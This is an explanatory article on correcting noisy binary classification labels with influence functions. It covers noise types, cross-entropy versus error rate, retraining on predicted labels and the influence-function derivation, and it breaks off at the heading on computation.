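# Influence-based relabelling in binary classification: when flipping training labels lowers test risk

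## What are noisy labels, and what does it mean to lower test risk?

Influence-based relabelling is a way to train a classifier when some of the training labels may be wrong. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on clean data would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. An example that raises this loss is a candidate for relabelling. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) argued in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* that when there are only two possible labels, flipping such an example's label lowers the loss on clean data more than deleting the example does. Their argument is for cross-entropy loss, and it applies even if the original label was correct.

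### The setting

A binary classifier learns from a training set. Each training example has an input, such as a chest X-ray or a credit application, and an observed label, 0 or 1, which may be wrong. For any input, the model outputs a probability that the label is 1. In this section, p is the probability that the trained model gives to an example's observed label. If the model outputs 0.8, then p is 0.8 for an example labelled 1 and 0.2 for an example labelled 0.

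The cross-entropy loss on one example is −ln p. In the case just given, it is 0.22 if the observed label is 1 and 1.61 if it is 0. The loss is zero only at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero; at p = 0.01 it is 4.61. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that this steep growth near zero makes cross-entropy sensitive to wrong labels. A good model gives a wrong label a low probability, so a few wrong labels can make up a large part of the total loss.

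Training looks for the parameters that minimise the training loss, which is the average cross-entropy on the training set, calculated as if every observed label were correct. Those parameters need not minimise test risk, the expected cross-entropy on new, correctly labelled data. Relabelling tries to narrow that gap. Nobody can compute test risk exactly, so practitioners estimate it on a reference set, a small set of clean examples that they keep out of training. Clean labels can't be taken for granted. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, although correcting them left the relative ranking of models unchanged.

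Most people who use a classifier care about its error rate, the share of new examples it puts in the wrong class. Cross-entropy can rank two models differently than error rate does. Suppose model A gives the true label a probability of 0.6 on each of ten test examples. It makes no errors, and its average cross-entropy is 0.51. Model B gives the true label 0.99 on nine of them and 0.4 on the tenth. Its error rate is 10%, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.10. B has the lower cross-entropy because it gives the true label much more probability on nine of the examples, which doesn't improve its error rate because that depends only on which side of one half the probability falls.

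Test loss and test error can also move in opposite directions while a single model trains. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, followed a 110-layer image classifier and found a stretch of training in which test cross-entropy got worse while the test error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and some of that confidence is misplaced on new data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that when language models train repeatedly on the same text, validation loss can rise while scores on multiple-choice tests keep improving, because those scores depend only on which answer has the lowest loss.

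Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split a classifier's cross-entropy into two parts. Calibration error is the part that could be removed by adjusting the output probabilities after training. Refinement error is what remains after the best such adjustment, and it reflects how well the model separates the classes. They found that the two reach their minimum at different points in training. Relabelling may therefore lower test risk by improving calibration, class separation or both, but only better separation gives much reason to expect fewer classification errors. Kong and colleagues measured test loss in their main experiments, which fits their theorem but doesn't show whether the error rate fell.

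### Where wrong labels come from

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, listed subjective judgement, data-entry errors and inadequate information as causes of wrong labels. A doctor, for example, may be unable to run the test that would settle a diagnosis. Larger datasets brought other causes. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, describe how fraud experts who have no time to examine every case write labelling rules instead. A program then applies these rules, including any errors in them, to the whole dataset. Crowd workers follow their instructions with varying care, and a few are malicious. Developers who scrape the web often use a search engine's results as labels, and these can be wrong.

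Language models are a newer source of noisy labels. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a study of software vulnerability records, describes their use in place of human annotators as increasingly common and treats it as an open question whether these cheap labels help a classifier more than their noise hurts it. Finally, someone may change labels on purpose. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) looks for the smallest set of training labels that would reverse one chosen prediction if changed, which an attacker could use.

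Theorists sort label noise by what the chance of a flip depends on. For an input x, let ρ₁(x) be the probability that an example whose true label is 1 is labelled 0, and let ρ₀(x) be the probability that an example whose true label is 0 is labelled 1.

- **Symmetric noise:** ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the same constant. A clerk who mistypes one label in twenty, whatever the case, produces noise of this type.
- **Class-conditional noise:** ρ₁ and ρ₀ are constants but may differ. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, created it in a collection of chest X-rays when they changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative and left the negative labels alone.
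- **Instance-dependent noise:** ρ₁ and ρ₀ vary with x. Radiologists misread a blurred scan more often than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to get wrong labels.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) adds the condition that ρ₁(x) + ρ₀(x) stays below 1 for every x. If the sum is 1, an example is equally likely to be labelled 1 whichever class it belongs to, so the label contains no information about its true class. If the sum is above 1, a label is evidence for the opposite class, and this can't be detected without some clean data.

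Symmetric noise is the easiest to simulate, and Kong and colleagues used it in their robustness experiments. Real noise tends to be harder to handle, so a method that copes with random flips may still struggle with real mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark for finding names in text, on which real mistakes by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder to cope with than simulated ones.

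### When is an example mislabelled?

If every input has exactly one true class, an example is mislabelled when its observed label differs from that class. George and colleagues call this the deterministic case. Images of handwritten digits usually fit it.

Many inputs do not determine their label, though. Two loan applicants can submit identical forms, yet one repays and the other defaults. Such an input has a probability for each class rather than one true label. George and colleagues consider an input whose label is one class with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. If the training set contains an example with the 1% label, that label may not be a mistake, because such cases do occur. But a procedure that looks for labels that differ from those of similar examples will probably flag it.

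George and colleagues count an example as mislabelled if the true probability of its observed label, given the input, falls below a chosen threshold. An example whose label has a true probability of 1% is therefore mislabelled under a 5% threshold but not under a 0.5% threshold. This true probability is generally unknown, and it differs from p, which comes from a model that may itself have learned from wrong labels. They argue that the threshold suits pipelines that aim to recover the majority class, but warn that it fits badly where rare cases matter, as in work on fairness.

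The choice also matters for test risk. Consider a group of inputs whose true label is 1 in 1% of cases. A model that outputs 0.01 for them has an expected cross-entropy of 0.056, the lowest possible. If someone treats the rare 1s in the training set as errors and changes them to 0, and the retrained model outputs 0.001, its expected cross-entropy is 0.070. The predicted probabilities are now less accurate, but the error rate is still 1% because both models always predict 0.

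Scarce data also makes label errors hard to identify. If a region of the input space holds only a few examples with mixed labels, the classes may overlap there, the region may lie on the border between two single-class regions, or someone may have mislabelled an example. George and colleagues note that one can rarely tell which from the data alone. Brodley and Friedl called correct examples that look like errors "exceptions".

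### Mislabelled examples and harmful examples

A training example is harmful if it has positive influence, meaning that giving it more weight in training would raise the loss on the reference set. This definition does not depend on whether the label is correct. Kong and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the digit 1 from 7 and cats from dogs, without flipping any labels, and found the most harmful training images for particular test images. These were odd-looking members of the correct class.

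The overlap between harmful and mislabelled examples varies considerably with the data. Jørgensen and colleagues first trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. For one misclassified test image, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels. When they averaged influence over all misclassified test images, a cut-off of 0.5 caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others. On the chest X-rays, only three of the ten most harmful scans for one test case had flipped labels, so flipping all ten would have changed seven labels that the experimenters had left alone. Some of the other scans contained odd patterns or artefacts. Ten scans for a single patient are weak evidence, and the influence estimates for the X-rays used only the last layer of the network, so part of the difference may be estimation error.

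A wrong label can also be harmless, or even useful. Suppose a model outputs the same probability for every input, and the two classes are equally common in the population. If a training set of ten happens to contain six 1s, the trained model outputs 0.6 and has a test risk of 0.714. Mislabelling one of the 1s as a 0 makes the training set balanced, like the population. The model then outputs 0.5, and its test risk falls to 0.693, the lowest it can reach.

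Difficulty is also distinct from label error, though people often use it as a proxy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models get wrong, have wrong labels. The estimate relies partly on a single annotator, but even a much lower figure would mean that a search for hard examples also finds many errors. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), by contrast, flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of a language model's training examples did not stop those examples from damaging performance. Each label recorded which of two answers was better, so flipping would have corrected any that were reversed, and most of the damage evidently had another cause.

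Influence-based relabelling targets training examples that are harmful, meaning those estimated to raise test risk. Kong and colleagues write that they want better performance from these examples and are not trying to recover their true labels. In some cases, therefore, the method replaces a correct label with a false one because the estimated test risk is lower with the false label.

### What to do with a suspect example

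Someone who suspects an example has four main choices, which differ in what the example goes on contributing to the training loss.

| Choice | Contribution to the training loss | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | −ln p | Input and observed label | A wrong label keeps its full pull on the model |
| Down-weight | −w ln p, with w between 0 and 1 | Input and label, at reduced strength | A correct label loses force, and a wrong one keeps some |
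| Remove | Nothing | Neither | The input, which may be perfectly good |
| Relabel | −ln(1 − p) | Input, at full strength | The observed label; if it was correct, the training set gains an error |

George and colleagues describe a halfway option, which is to discard the label but keep the input and train with a method that can learn from unlabelled data. This preserves the mix of inputs but, like removal, loses whatever information the label held.

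Wrongly flagging correctly labelled examples does more harm under relabelling than under removal. When data is plentiful, deleting a few correct examples does little damage as long as enough similar ones remain, whereas flipping their labels adds wrong labels at full weight. Removal becomes dangerous when the wrongly flagged examples come mainly from a rare group.

Removal also has a longer history than relabelling. Researchers were pruning training sets for nearest-neighbour classifiers in 1972, and in the 1990s Brodley and Friedl developed the idea into a filter that works with any learning algorithm. They trained several classifiers on one part of the data, used them to predict the labels of the rest, and deleted the examples where most or all of the classifiers disagreed with the observed label. On a two-class credit-approval dataset with about 20% wrong labels, a majority filter raised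 a linear classifier's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.5%. On records of bush fires in Australia, with no noise added, the same kind of filter cut the number of days with a fire from 972 to about 49. A decision tree's accuracy still rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, but predicting "no fire" every day would score roughly the same. Brodley and Friedl left relabelling for future work and suggested changing a label only where the classifiers agreed on the new one.

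## Do wrong labels always raise test risk?

Wrong labels do not always raise test risk, and sometimes they damage only the predicted probabilities. With enough data, symmetric noise raises cross-entropy but leaves the error rate of the best classifier unchanged. Noise that flips one class's labels more often than the other's can raise both. In some cases, a classifier makes fewer errors because some of its training labels are wrong.

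### Symmetric noise

Take an input whose true label is 1 with probability q, and suppose that annotators flip every label with probability r. The observed label is 1 if the true label is 1 and nobody flipped it, which has probability q(1 − r), or if the true label is 0 and someone did flip it, which has probability (1 − q)r. Adding these gives the probability that the observed label is 1:

q̃ = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = (1 − 2r)q + r

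A flexible model that minimises cross-entropy on unlimited noisy data learns q̃ instead of q. The two are related by q̃ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(q − ½). As long as r is below one half, q̃ and q lie on the same side of one half, so the best decision stays the same, although the learned probability is closer to one half.

For example, let r = 0.2 and q = 0.9. The model learns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Its expected cross-entropy on clean labels is −0.9 ln 0.74 − 0.1 ln 0.26 = 0.406, compared with 0.325 for a model that outputs 0.9. The noise raises cross-entropy by about 0.081 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) but doesn't change the error rate, because both models predict 1 and are wrong 10% of the time. The increase grows as q moves away from ½, from zero at q = ½ to 0.223 nats at q = 1, where the model outputs 0.8.

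Anyone who knows r can correct this error by computing (q̃ − r)/(1 − 2r), which turns 0.74 back into 0.9. In Berta and colleagues' terms, symmetric noise adds calibration error but no refinement error when data is unlimited.

The same formula applies to a classifier's error rate. If its true error rate is e, its error rate on noisy labels is r + (1 − 2r)e. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this result to Angluin and Laird (1988). With 20% noise (r = 0.2), classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% have noisy error rates of 23% and 26%. The better classifier still has the lower error rate, so someone who picks the one with the fewest errors on enough noisy data will pick the better one.

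Some learning methods lose this protection because label noise violates their assumptions. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated two bell-shaped clusters, with 90% of the examples in one class, and flipped 30% of the labels. They showed that the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the closest training examples, still approaches the lowest possible value of 7.0% as the training set grows. By their formula, the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, approaches about 8.6% instead. After the flips, each observed class is a mixture of both clusters, so the fitted curves are wrong and the boundary is misplaced. When the two classes are equally common, the errors cancel and the boundary is correct.

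### Unequal flip rates

Under class-conditional noise, the probability that the observed label is 1 becomes

q̃ = (1 − ρ₁)q + ρ₀(1 − q)

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the flip rates for true 1s and true 0s. Setting q̃ to one half shows where the model will now switch from predicting 0 to predicting 1:

q = (½ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Suppose a hospital records 40% of its positive cases as negative and records every negative case correctly. Then q̃ = 0.6q, and the model predicts 1 only if the true probability is above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. For patients with a true probability of 0.7, the model outputs 0.42 and predicts 0. This is wrong for 70% of them, while the best prediction, 1, would be wrong for 30%. The model's expected cross-entropy on these patients rises from 0.61 to 0.77.

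The overall harm depends on how many inputs have a true probability between 0.5 and 0.83. No inputs fall in this range if every input has exactly one true class. The model then outputs 0.6 for every positive and 0 for every negative, so it makes no classification errors, but its log loss on each positive is 0.51 nats.

The model in this example still ranks patients correctly, because q̃ rises with q. Lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would restore the best decisions, but choosing 0.3 requires knowing the flip rates. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) describes methods that estimate these rates from "anchor points", inputs that certainly belong to one class. If the model outputs 0.6 for a patient who is certainly positive, then ρ₁ must be 0.4.

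Instance-dependent noise can also distort the ranking. Suppose annotators flip 30% of the labels of blurred scans in both classes, and none of the labels of sharp ones. A blurred scan with q = 0.9 then has q̃ = 0.66, while a sharp scan with q = 0.7 stays at 0.7. The model makes the right decision on both but ranks them in the wrong order, and no adjustment that uses only the output probability can fix this. The best decisions don't change as long as the flip rate at each input is the same for both classes and below one half.

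If the flip rates vary with both the input and the class, even the best decision may be impossible to recover. For example, if 60% of a group of inputs have the observed label 1, annotators may have flipped 40% of labels that were all truly 1, or 60% of labels that were all truly 0. Both cases would produce the same data, however much was collected. Im and Grigas proved that, for this type of noise, every method trained only on noisy labels has a worst-case error above a constant proportional to the average noise rate. They concluded that learning then needs either some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

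### The cost of noise when data is limited

Even when label noise doesn't change the best decisions, it makes them harder to find. In the earlier example, 20% symmetric noise shrank the gap between two classifiers from 5 percentage points to 3. At 40% noise, the gap would be 1 point. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so symmetric noise at rate r multiplies the required sample by about 1/(1 − 2r)², which is 2.8 at r = 0.2, 25 at r = 0.4 and 100 at r = 0.45.

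Diochnos gives a proof of a precise version. Suppose a learner chooses among N classifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks the one that disagrees least with the noisy labels. Its true error rate will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²)

With 1,000 classifiers, a target error rate of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, about 23,500 examples are enough at 20% noise. At 40% noise, the formula gives about 212,000. These numbers are enough for any distribution of inputs, so an easy problem may need far fewer.

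For nearest-neighbour classifiers the penalty can be milder. Cannings and colleagues found that symmetric noise at rate r multiplies the variance part of the excess error (the error above the lowest possible rate) by 1/(1 − 2r)² and leaves the bias part unchanged. Voting over more neighbours offsets some of the extra variance. Under their smoothness conditions, with 20 input features and 20% noise, using about 2.3 times as many neighbours limits the increase in excess error to about 19% in the limit of large samples.

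Label noise can also help. Suppose a borderline tumour has a 60% chance of being malignant. Doctors are more likely to mislabel a benign tumour that looks malignant than a malignant one, so suppose they mislabel 30% of the benign tumours and 10% of the malignant ones. The share of malignant labels among such tumours rises from 60% to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%. The larger majority means a classifier needs fewer examples to identify the majority class. Cannings and colleagues proved that noise of this kind near the decision boundary lowers the error rate of nearest-neighbour classifiers in large samples, and believed theirs was the first formal result to show that label noise can help with classification. This noise doesn't improve the predicted probabilities, though, since a model that learned 0.66 for these tumours would have a slightly higher cross-entropy on the true labels than one that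 learned 0.6.

### Training on noisy labels unchanged

If noise often leaves the best decisions intact, it may be reasonable to ignore it. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, studied how well this can work. They define the relative signal strength at an input, which for two classes is

(q̃ − ½)/(q − ½)

or zero if q̃ and q are on opposite sides of one half. Under symmetric noise it equals 1 − 2r everywhere, so it is 0.6 at 20% noise. In the hospital example it is 0.2 for a patient who is certainly positive and zero for a patient with q = 0.7.

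Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the signal strength exceeds some value κ on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. On the remaining inputs it may be zero. Their lower bound says that, for any method trained on n noisy examples, there is a problem in this family on which its expected excess error is at least

ε/2 + a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n)

The first part comes from the inputs without a guaranteed signal. There, the noisy labels may not show which class is more likely, so a learner can do no better than guessing, which is wrong half the time.

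Their upper bound is for a learner that treats every observed label as correct and picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. Its expected excess error is at most

ε + a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n)

where V measures how rich the set of available classifiers is, and the bound ignores logarithmic factors. This requires the set to contain the best classifier for the noisy labels. The proof gives up on the weak-signal inputs, which cost at most ε. On the others, a wrong decision raises the true excess error by |2q − 1| and the noisy excess error by |2q̃ − 1|, which is more than κ times as large. A learner with a noisy excess error of 1% therefore has a true excess error of at most 1%/κ on these inputs, and standard learning theory bounds the noisy excess error.

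The two bounds have nearly the same form, so no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee much less error across the whole family than one that ignores the noise. Im and Grigas reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, but with a looser upper bound. If the two flip rates sum to 0.4, their bound allows the noise to raise the error rate by 1.2, which is no restriction because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

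Both of Zhu and colleagues' bounds concern the error rate, so "nearly the best possible" doesn't extend to cross-entropy, which symmetric noise raises even when ε is zero. The learner in the theorem also differs from a typical neural network. A large network can fit individual wrong labels, and they acknowledge that specialised methods often do much better than plain training in that case. They suggest computing features without using the labels, then fitting a linear classifier to the noisy labels. On CIFAR-10N, a set of small images in ten classes labelled by people, this reached 95.7% accuracy with the worst set of labels, about 40% of which were wrong, compared with 96.3% for the best specialised method they tested. Their classifier came first on the other four CIFAR-10N label sets, but its features came from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and they note that overall accuracy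 depends on the quality of the features. The comparison shows that a simple classifier on good features can tolerate many wrong labels, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of ignoring the label noise.

Ignoring label noise can greatly reduce accuracy in practice. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), image classifiers trained with 60% symmetric noise gained 28 to 47 percentage points of accuracy when they were retrained without the labels that an audit had flagged. In a ten-class problem, symmetric noise doesn't change the best prediction for any input until 90% of the labels are wrong, so most of the accuracy lost to noise must have come from how the networks learned from a limited sample.

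### Retraining on the model's own predictions

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, instead train a model on the noisy labels, replace every label with the model's predicted class, and train again on the same inputs. This method needs no clean data, and for binary labels it means flipping every label that differs from the model's prediction.

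Their proof uses two classes, written +1 and −1, with inputs of the form

x = y(1 + u)μ + z

Here y is the true label, μ is a fixed vector, u is a random positive number and z is Gaussian noise at right angles to μ. Because u is positive, every example lies at least a margin γ, the length of μ, from the boundary between the classes. Each label flips with probability r. The classifier is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and predicts the class of a new input from the sign of its inner product with that average.

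Flipping a fraction r of the labels multiplies the average's component along μ by 1 − 2r. The perpendicular component is pure noise and shrinks only as more examples are averaged. If the first model's predictions on the training set are more accurate than the observed labels, retraining on those predictions recovers some of the lost signal. The gain is largest for examples far from the boundary, where the model can confidently correct a wrong label. But each example's own label also contributes to its prediction. With d features of roughly unit variance, that contribution is about d/n, so when data is scarce the model tends to repeat the wrong labels.

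Das and colleagues prove that retraining improves accuracy if r is close enough to one half and the number of examples is in the right range. For a fixed margin, and ignoring constants, that range is

(d/(1 − 2r)²) log(d/(1 − 2r)²) ≲ n ≲ d²/(1 − 2r)²

The paper gives no numerical value for "close enough". It describes the lower limit as nearly tight, because every method in its setting needs at least on the order of d/(1 − 2r)² examples to reach a given accuracy. The upper limit may only reflect the method of proof.

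They illustrate the effect with 50 features, 300 training examples and 40% flipped labels. With well-separated classes (γ² = 0.5), retraining raises test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With closer classes (γ² = 0.3), accuracy is 68% both before and after. The theorem doesn't cover either case, because its bound on the retrained model's error requires more than 2,000 examples even for the well-separated classes. Retraining can therefore help outside the proven range, but it doesn't always.

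A variant of full retraining keeps only the examples whose predicted and observed labels agree, and drops the rest instead of relabelling them. Das and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the labels to protect privacy. At the strongest noise setting, only 33% of the observed labels were correct. The first model reached 57.8% accuracy, full retraining 60.1% and the agreement variant 63.8%. The variant used only about 31% of the examples, but 76% of the labels it kept were correct.

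A model's agreement with a label is weaker evidence that the label is correct when there are only two classes. A wrong prediction and a wrong label then always match, so the filter keeps the example, whereas with ten classes they usually differ and the filter catches it. If a binary model is right 65% of the time, labels are right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 69% of the labels that match the model's predictions are correct. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the model learned from those same labels.

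### Combining predictions with observed labels

Both versions of retraining use the observed label crudely. In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) derived the best way to combine the observed label with the model's prediction for binary Gaussian data without a guaranteed margin. The new training label is a number between −1 and +1 that reflects the probability of each class given the observed label and the prediction. When the classes are equally common, the new label takes the opposite sign to the observed one only if the model's evidence alone gives the other class a probability above 1 − r, where r is the noise rate. This threshold is 55% at 45% noise and 95% at 5% noise. An example whose new label is zero has no effect on their classifier, which amounts to removing it. Their method also subtracts a term of order d/n to correct for the influence of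 an example's own label on its prediction.

They tested a practical version on two binary image tasks with 45% of the labels flipped, fitting a linear classifier to features from a pretrained network. The table shows average test accuracy over three runs.

| Task and stage | Full retraining | Agreement only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays, before retraining | 64.6% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
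| After 1 round | 67.2% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| After 10 rounds | 68.1% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| Pho or ramen, before retraining | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| After 1 round | 61.3% | 63.6% | 60.5% |
| After 10 rounds | 62.6% | 64.9% | 76.6% |

The combined labels did worst after one round and best after ten. On the X-rays, the final differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so only the food result clearly favours the combined labels. Javanmard and colleagues proved that retraining helps if the first model is poor enough, but found that it can make an already good model worse.

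Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, analysed repeatedly retraining a model on its own output when the classes overlap, so that even the best possible classifier makes errors. They used a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but its predictions matched their simulations. Most of the gain came from correcting noisy labels, and it was largest for medium-sized datasets. Without label noise, retraining improved a linear model's error rate by less than 0.4%. Too many rounds made performance worse, and unequal class sizes made it harder to learn from the predicted labels alone.

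Two papers extend the argument beyond these simple models. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained on answers that are sometimes wrong. After an early phase of training, the method replaces some of the given answers with ones in which the model is growing more confident. The paper proves that this lowers the effective noise rate if the correct answer is sufficiently ahead of its competitors. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) emphasises the risk of replacing labels. Even when an observed label is poor, the model's prediction may be unreliable too, because the same noisy labels may have distorted what the model learned. Replacement helps only if the prediction is more reliable than the label it replaces.

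### Why both results can be true

Zhu and colleagues show that ignoring label noise is nearly optimal in the worst case, while Das and colleagues improve on a model that ignores it. These results are compatible. The lower bound means that, for every method, some problem in a large family is hard. It doesn't mean that every problem is hard, or that plain training is the best choice for a particular one. Das and colleagues chose a favourable problem, with a margin between the classes, and showed that retraining helps there.

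Das and colleagues also improved a particular estimator. Their first model averages the labelled inputs, whereas the learner in the upper bound of Zhu and colleagues searches for the classifier with the fewest training errors. The bounds ignore constant factors, so a "nearly optimal" method can still be improved. Halving the error on every problem would be a great practical success, but it wouldn't change the order of either bound. Das and colleagues prove that the number of examples their first model needs already has the smallest possible order, d/(1 − 2r)², so retraining can lower the model's error but can't improve on that order.

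Retraining can also raise cross-entropy without changing any decisions, as relabelling rare but correct 1s did in an earlier example. If retraining moves the output from 0.74 to 0.99 for inputs with q = 0.9, expected cross-entropy on those inputs rises from 0.406 to 0.470. This problem doesn't arise in the setting of Das and colleagues, where every input has exactly one true class.

Retraining also cannot recover information that the noisy labels lack. In the hospital example, the first model predicts 0 for patients with a true probability of 0.7, so retraining would relabel all the positives among them as negative and reinforce the mistake. The lower bound applies to any method that uses only noisy labels, including retraining, but not to one that also uses a clean reference set, which could show that most of these patients are positive.

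## How can the effect of deleting or relabelling an example be estimated without retraining?

A direct way to test a change to the training data is to delete an example or flip its label, retrain, and see whether the loss on a clean reference set falls. Testing both changes on each of 50,000 training examples would take 100,000 training runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used retraining only to check its influence scores, and even that took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor).

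Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation on an already trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points with an outsized effect on a regression, often in tiny datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute them for modern classifiers.

### The effect of a little extra weight

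Let θ be the model's parameters, L(θ) the training loss, and ℓ(θ) the cross-entropy on one particular training example. Training finds the parameters θ̂ at which L is lowest. The gradient (the vector of first derivatives) is zero there:

∇L(θ̂) = 0

Now give the example a small extra weight w, so that training minimises L(θ) + wℓ(θ) instead. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where

∇L(θ̂ + Δ) + w∇ℓ(θ̂ + Δ) = 0

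If Δ is small, the first term is approximately ∇L(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian at θ̂. Since ∇L(θ̂) is zero, only HΔ remains. The second term is approximately wg, where g is the gradient of the example's own loss at θ̂. The error in that step is of order w times Δ, a product of two small quantities. This leaves HΔ + wg ≈ 0, so

Δ ≈ −w H⁻¹g

The example pushes the parameters in the direction −g, which lowers its own loss, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move in response. They move a long way in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, because this barely raises the total loss on the other examples, and hardly move in directions where it curves steeply.

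The derivation assumes that training has reached an optimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change is small. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first two conditions if trained to convergence. Deep networks generally don't, because their Hessians have no inverse (*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, 2025). The third condition matters even for simple models. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact effects of removing and of reweighting each training example in a classifier of clothing images, and found that the two could rank the examples differently.

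The last step is from the parameters to test risk. Let v be the gradient of the loss on the reference set. A small movement Δ changes that loss by about v·Δ, so

change in reference loss ≈ −w v·H⁻¹g

The quantity −v·H⁻¹g is the example's influence, which is positive for a harmful example. Kong and colleagues use the same sign, but some other papers don't. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores the effect of removing an example, so a harmful one gets a negative score when the measured quantity is a loss. *LoRIF* (2026) leaves out the minus sign, which also reverses the ranking. Anyone who borrows code for relabelling needs to check its sign convention, because using the wrong one would flip the most helpful labels.

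### From extra weight to deletion and relabelling

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the training loss, where n is the number of examples. Deleting one is therefore the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n:

change from deleting ≈ (1/n) v·H⁻¹g

To relabel an example, take away the original and add a copy with the same input and the new label. The original gets an extra weight of −1/n and the copy gets +1/n. If g_old and g_new are the gradients with the old and new labels, adding the two effects gives

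Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹(g_old − g_new)

change from relabelling ≈ (1/n) v·H⁻¹(g_old − g_new)

Koh and Liang handle a label flip by gradually shifting weight from a copy of the example with the old label to one with the new label. A method based on small changes therefore works even though the label can only be 0 or 1. However, their printed approximation for a changed example has a stray minus sign, and so does the label-repair formula in Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Either formula, used as printed, would move the model away from the new label.

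The earlier model, trained on six 1s and four 0s, provides a worked example. It outputs 0.6 for every input, although the two classes are equally common. Let θ be the log-odds of the output. The gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for an example labelled 1 and 0.6 for one labelled 0. The Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the reference gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An example labelled 1 has an influence of −0.1 × (−0.4)/0.24 = 0.167, so it is harmful.

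| Change to one of the 1s | Estimated change in test risk | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −0.017 | −0.014 |
| Flip it to 0 | −0.042 | −0.020 |

The estimates have the right sign and the right order, but the one for flipping is twice the true change because a weight of 1/10, with ten examples, isn't small. With 1,000 examples in the same proportions, the estimate for a single flip is within 1% of the true change.

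Kong and colleagues use the estimates only to choose which labels to flip, then retrain once on the altered data. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest adding the estimated Δ to the parameters instead of retraining. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this for deletion in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, using a language model trained on school maths problems, 20% of which had wrong answers. The model's accuracy was 81.7%. Adding Koh and Liang's estimate of Δ raised it to 82.5%, and adding a newer estimate that tracks the model through training raised it to 89.9%. Retraining without the bad examples gave 92.3%, so retraining once is still worthwhile when enough compute is available.

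### What makes an example influential

In logistic regression, the formula separates into parts that are easy to interpret. Write the labels as −1 and +1, and let x, y and p be a training example's input, label and fitted probability. Its influence on a single reference example is

−y y_ref (1 − p)(1 − p_ref) x_ref·H⁻¹x

The factor 1 − p is close to zero if the model fits the example well. A mislabelled example usually has a low p, so it tends to have a large influence, either positive or negative. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, after allowing for the rest of the training data.

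Koh and Liang used a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s to show why the Hessian matters. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appears helpful and every other image appears harmful. With the Hessian, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

### How to compute it

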